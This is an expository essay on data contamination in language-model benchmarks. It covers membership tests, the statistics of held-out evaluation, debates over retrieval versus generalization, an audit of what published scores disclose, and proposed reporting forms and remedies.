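Researchers rarely know what a released model trained on, so they can't easily check how often such tests miss. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got around this by training models on problems they chose themselves. They fine-tuned three models on 200 mathematics problems with solutions, going through the set 10 or 20 times, and held out another 200. They then checked whether standard membership tests, which use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer's text, could tell the two sets apart.

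The AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.65. For the two Qwen3 models, one of the tests rose by only 3 to 4 points over 20 passes. For DeepSeek-Math, it was already about 0.65 before this training, so part of that signal came from some difference between the two sets of text and not from memorization. The study didn't measure what score randomly relabelled problems would produce, which would have shown how far above chance 0.65 is.

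*Beyond Compression* also reports two behavioural tests. One gives the model the first 40% of a problem and asks for the final answer. The other gives it the whole problem and forbids any reasoning. Neither separated the sets reliably, because the answers mixed recitation, unfinished working and ordinary problem-solving.

The audit shows that these tests often fail to recognize items on which a model has certainly trained, some of them 20 times. A developer who runs them on a new model and finds an AUC of 0.55 has therefore learned very little about whether the model saw the benchmark. The audit doesn't prove that the models had memorized all 200 problems. Twenty passes in batches of 32 come to only about 125 updates, and the models may not have retained some of the solutions.

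### Recall and skill in the same answer

If a model produces a flag without access to its program, that can prove the model was exposed to the flag or its solution. Failing to produce the flag is only weak evidence against exposure, because the model may have stored the solution in a form that the question didn't bring out.

Recall tests also detect stored text, so they can miss a narrow skill that a model has learned without storing any. A model whose only skill is the shortcut of always multiplying the divisors may be unable to complete the counting question from its first half, may never have seen the answer 401, and may show no statistical trace of the test. It would then pass every check for recall.

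A model may have seen a solution in training without needing it to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could recite the fix for the username fault, but the fix only replaces one symbol in a pattern with another. A competent programmer could find it from the bug report in minutes, so a model that can recite it may also be able to work it out. OpenAI's clearest cases of recall helping a model involve tests that require details the task doesn't state, which the model couldn't have worked out through skill alone. When a task is well specified, exposure could have anything from a decisive effect to none.

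A model can draw on both memory and skill for the same answer. In the `edit_only` task, the model recalled the name of a parameter, but it still had to find the right place in the code and write code that passed the tests. A tester could add the name to the task description and see whether models that don't know Django 4.1 can then complete the task.

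## What counts as generalization, and what published scores disclose

Whether near-duplicates matter depends on what someone wants to learn from a score. Some researchers hold that a score doesn't show how well a system will handle new problems unless developers keep training and test data strictly apart. Others see training on every common kind of task as a sensible way to build a useful system, and on that view near-duplicates belong in the training data.

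### What a held-out test guarantees

The case for keeping test problems separate from training problems comes from statistics. Training picks the model that makes the fewest errors on a sample of problems, in the hope that it will also make few on the population the sample came from. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization. Because training fits the model to the sample, the model's error rate there underestimates its error rate on the population, and an unbiased estimate requires problems that were not used in training.

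Let A be the model's accuracy over the whole population of problems and S its score on n test problems. If the tester draws those problems at random from the population, and nothing about them influenced the model, then S is right on average, and the chance of a large error is small:

P(|S − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 test problems, the chance that the score is off by 5 points or more is at most 1.3%. This holds for any model, however it arrives at its answers. A tester who meets both conditions therefore doesn't have to settle whether the model really reasons.

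Reiter (2024) says in *I'm very worried about data contamination* that nobody should evaluate language models on the part of the internet they trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues use the slogan "True hold-out has never been tried", and present their search of Olmo 3's data as a step towards testing with training and test data strictly separated.

But the guarantee doesn't require test problems to be unlike training problems. In the textbook case both come from the same population, so some will resemble each other by chance. If tutors and examiners often write questions on the counting template, a model may train on a version with 4 and 7, be tested on one with 3 and 5, and later get one with 8 and 9 from a user. Its test score is still right on average for that population.

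The guarantee fails when test problems have more close matches in the training data than other problems do. That happens when people repost a benchmark's questions, discuss them and generate variants. This partly justifies Angulo and colleagues' rule of treating a paraphrase of a benchmark item differently from a question a tutor wrote independently, since only the paraphrase exists because the problem was on the test.

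### Retrieval, templates and novelty

A stronger criticism is that language models only do what Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls "universal approximate retrieval", which means rebuilding a likely continuation word by word from what they absorbed in training, without storing exact documents. He compares benchmark success to correctly answering the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning when it was first asked, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

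His evidence comes from planning problems, such as finding a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the block problems. When his group disguised the names of the actions and objects, its accuracy fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs were unaffected. So GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar names. We would expect this if it relied on retrieval, but also if it reasoned using the meanings of words. GPT-4 is also a 2023 model, so its failures don't show how current models perform.

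Kambhampati's view of fine-tuning is harder to test. He argues that training a model on solved planning problems would only convert planning into retrieval, even if accuracy rose, which implies that no success after practice could count as planning. The iGSM experiments are some evidence against this view, because the models solved problems on templates that the researchers had kept out of training. Kambhampati could answer that the models retrieved the individual steps and combined them. But much mathematical research also consists of recombining known steps, so "retrieval" in this broad sense no longer separates the weak cases from the impressive ones.

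In a July 2024 statement reproduced in the forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, says that someone who has memorized how to solve ax + b = c is still doing retrieval, "applied to templates rather than pointwise answers". He distinguishes this from the more valuable ability to work out the method from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division alone. He thought language models couldn't do this by themselves and so needed dense examples of everything. The poster found the statement convincing. One commenter doubted that the two abilities differ in kind, and asked why a student who improvises couldn't simply be a later version of one who memorizes.

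Chollet changed his assessment within months, as the programmer Simon Willison's dated collection of Chollet's remarks shows. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training puzzles, so practice with the format probably helped, but Chollet evidently didn't think it explained the result.

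His earlier framework has lasted better than his 2024 verdict. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can "buy" skill at any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone doesn't measure the ability to learn. He separates two kinds of generalization:

- *System-centric* generalization means handling situations that the system hasn't met.
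- *Developer-aware* generalization means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has met.

Suppose a developer notices the counting template in a benchmark and writes a program that generates thousands of practice questions with random divisors. A model that then solves the question with divisors 3 and 5 for the first time has generalized in the system-centric sense but not in the developer-aware sense. If the practice taught it a procedure that works for all divisors, Chollet might not call its success on that template generalization. He says that a sorting program that someone has proved correct does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty, even though it is ideal for anyone who needs a list sorted.

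### The case for covering everything

Chollet himself gives a practical argument for broad coverage. In February 2024 he wrote, as quoted by Willison, "You don't need intelligence to achieve usefulness across a set of known, fixed scenarios." *On the Measure of Intelligence* likewise accepts task performance as the right measure "if and only if handling the task as initially specified is the end goal". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also say that training on the kind of task in a benchmark "is not a malpractice".

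Spiesberger and colleagues accept as valid the objection to their own work that developers may reasonably aim to bring all common tasks within the training distribution, and that language models may be useful even if their generalization is largely shallow. They reply that anyone who takes this approach should state openly that the usual assumptions behind a test score no longer hold. They add that even flawless interpolation between training examples may not be equivalent in practice to handling problems outside the range of those examples.

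A model that is a good choice for one user can be a poor basis for another user's forecast. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 90% of problems that closely resemble problems in its training data and 50% of equally hard problems that don't.

| Problems | Share with a close relative | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark | 75% | 80% |
| Routine coding requests | 95% | 88% |
| Unfamiliar research problems | 5% | 52% |

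Someone who wants routine code written would get better results than the benchmark suggests. Every MBPP exercise has a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data, and most requests to flatten a list or count some numbers presumably have one too. Removing these duplicates from training would make the score less contaminated, but it would also make the model less useful to this person. Removing exact copies of test problems would not have this drawback, because a memorized answer such as 401 doesn't help with any other request.

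Even for routine work, though, coverage is enough only if it includes the exceptions. About 39% of pairs of whole numbers picked at random from a large range have a common factor greater than 1, and multiplying the divisors can give a wrong count for any of them. A programmer whose model learned from textbook pairs could get code that works in every example they try and later fails without warning. Kambhampati adds that generated code never comes with a guarantee of correctness, so he wants separate programs to check what language models propose.

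A person forecasting performance on unfamiliar research would overestimate it by 28 points if they relied on the benchmark in the table. They also need to know whether the unfamiliar problems will be longer, combine methods in new ways or require new methods, as in OMEGA. Trends can also mislead them. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these jumps largely vanish when every model gets the same practice first.

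Coverage is still useful to the forecaster. In the First Proof test, systems solved research problems partly by finding obscure references and patiently applying well-worn techniques. A model with wide coverage may therefore do well on a larger share of research than the word "unfamiliar" suggests. The forecaster most needs the table's 5% figure, and nobody can work it out from a benchmark score.

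### What published documents leave out

Readers can weigh a score for their own purposes only if its publisher says how it was produced. Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model), 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two people who hadn't designed the study followed a written manual to code each document. They took the first capability score in the main text, even if a better-documented one came later, and searched for eight pieces of information. They coded each piece as fully stated, partly stated, absent or not applicable, with a page reference for anything they found.

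The results cover the 38 documents that remained after exclusions.

| Information about the score | Fully stated | Stated at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for subgroups of problems | 39% | 58% |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% |
| Control for direct contamination | 5% | 21% |
| Control for derivative contamination | 0% | 11% |
| Control for temporal contamination | 8% | 16% |
| Control for distributional contamination | 8% | 11% |
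| Control for answers acquired during the test | 5% | 38% |
| Whether fresh test items can be generated | 11% | 50% |

(The figures for answers acquired during the test use only the 21 documents where the model could reach something beyond its own weights.)

The elicitation budget is the effort put into getting answers from the model, including the software around it, the number of attempts and how the tester combined them. Five documents stated this budget fully. No document covered all five types of contamination. None of the 12 system cards mentioned a control for direct or distributional contamination of the score in question.

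The developers may still have made checks. The coders ignored controls that a document described for other benchmarks, and a system card may report dozens of evaluations in limited space. The audit shows what a reader can learn about one typical score.

The two coders also disagreed a good deal. The study measures their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

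A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the eight pieces of information, κ ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. One coder who recoded five documents reached 0.84 against their own earlier codes. κ can be 0 even when coders usually agree. For derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, but almost every code was "absent", so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. Pooling all eight items gives a higher κ of 0.46, but only because pooling lowers the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554, while the observed agreement stays at 0.759.

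The more serious disagreements were about thresholds. The coders often differed on whether a model could have reached outside information at all, and on how precisely a document must identify its testing software. On 11 documents, one coder accepted the description of the software and the other didn't, and the author who settled disputes coded all 11 as partial. The 13% figure therefore depends on a strict reading of "fully stated". The finding that no document covers all five types is more robust, because controls for several of the types were so rare.

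Some developers disclose more than this. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports an audit of about 6 million examples from 309 source tasks. It argues that training on related tasks doesn't imply that particular test questions leaked. By that distinction, a 4-and-7 problem would normally count as related material and stay in the training data. The paper also cites a rule from the developers of Tulu 3, another open model, who exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. On a 500-problem benchmark, 2% is 10 problems. Unless the developers also delete the individual matches, several datasets under the limit could together contain a good part of a test.

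### Four fields for each score

Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short four-field form to every published score. Their worked example uses a benchmark on finding the genes behind rare diseases.

| Field | What the reporter states | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Results for named subgroups, with the number of items and an interval | Four published subgroups |
| Elicitation | Software version, budget and attempts | A fixed version, one attempt, no retrieval |
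| Contamination controls | A status for each of the five types | Direct: controlled. Derivative and distributional: not controlled. Temporal: unknown |
| Regeneration | Whether anyone can produce fresh items | Only the fixed set is public |

The form accepts "unknown" with a reason: nobody outside could verify the answer, nobody checked, or the reporter is keeping it confidential. An outside tester of a closed model can't vouch for its training data, and requiring a definite answer would encourage testers to claim knowledge they don't have. Outside testers can always check for distributional contamination by altering the problems, and for acquired answers by examining their own test runs.

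The form can't stop a reporter from claiming a control that doesn't exist. Even the example claims more than its evidence supports. It lists acquired answers as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the records, but nobody had monitored whether the isolation held. Under the form's rules, the entry should be "unknown", and the accompanying checking program flags it.

### What each remedy would reveal

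A form records which controls a tester used. The controls themselves differ in cost and in who can apply them.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it can reveal | Possible without the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control benchmark | Finding a suitable second test | Whether a gain extends beyond one benchmark | Yes |
| Original and altered problems | Writing and checking new versions | Dependence on wording, numbers or one method | Yes |
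| Refreshed problems | Writing new problems indefinitely | Dependence on leaked items | Yes |
| Equal practice before the test | Further training of every model | A lead due to familiarity with the task | Yes, if the model can be downloaded |
| Scores split by nearest training item | Searching the training data | How accuracy changes with distance from training | No |

The control benchmark is the easiest check to run. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend one from the same field on which the model already scores well above chance, a condition that their own control for the murder mysteries didn't meet. The control must also leave room for improvement, since a model at 97% can hardly gain. An outsider can compare two releases of a model to see whether the newer one's gain extends to the control.

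Altered problems give more detail about what a model depends on, but only if the tester reports the uncertainty. Because each altered problem has an original, the calculation can use the pairs. If b of n problems are solved only in the original form and c only in the altered form, then

drop = (b − c) / n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 pairs, b = 30 and c = 12, the drop is 9 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 15. A tester can easily generate new numbers with a program. Versions on which the usual method fails take more work, because they require people who understand the mathematics.

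Benchmarks that rely on fresh problems need a continuing supply of them. *C²LEVA* (2024), a benchmark designed to prevent contamination, contrasts replacing test data after a leak with keeping it out of training. It notes that some kinds of data renew slowly, and that seemingly new data can contain old test material. Angulo and colleagues prefer publishing the program that generates the problems, so that anyone can make a new set. But a developer can also use that program to train a model, and for the research forecaster, a fresh problem from a known generator hardly counts as new.

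Giving models equal practice can correct scores that are too low as well as too high. Wang and Heckel applied their method to a benchmark where models diagnose patients from histories, examinations, laboratory results and scans. Models without task-specific training had low scores at first, but after practising they reached an accuracy comparable to doctors'. The later score is useful to a hospital that plans to train a model on its own cases, while the earlier score is more relevant to one that plans to use the model without further training.

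Only splitting scores by each problem's similarity to its nearest training item directly addresses the coder's and the forecaster's questions. In the invented case above, the developer would publish 90% for problems with a close relative and 50% for the rest, and each user could weight these scores by the mix of problems they expect. If the developer compared problems of equal difficulty, the split would also test the approximate retrieval view, which predicts that accuracy falls steeply away from the training data.

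The search is practical for those who hold the data. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded their 260 GB of text in about two days on eight processors, though all of Olmo 3's training data would take far longer. They suggest that someone release a small model trained to recognize semantic duplicates, so that judging would take less computation too. On a smaller scale, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about 5 million pairs, using exact matches, near-duplicate searches and judgements of meaning. Developers who run such a search to delete items already have most of what they need to report a split score. They could publish it without releasing any training text, but outsiders would have to trust them about which test problems resembled training problems.
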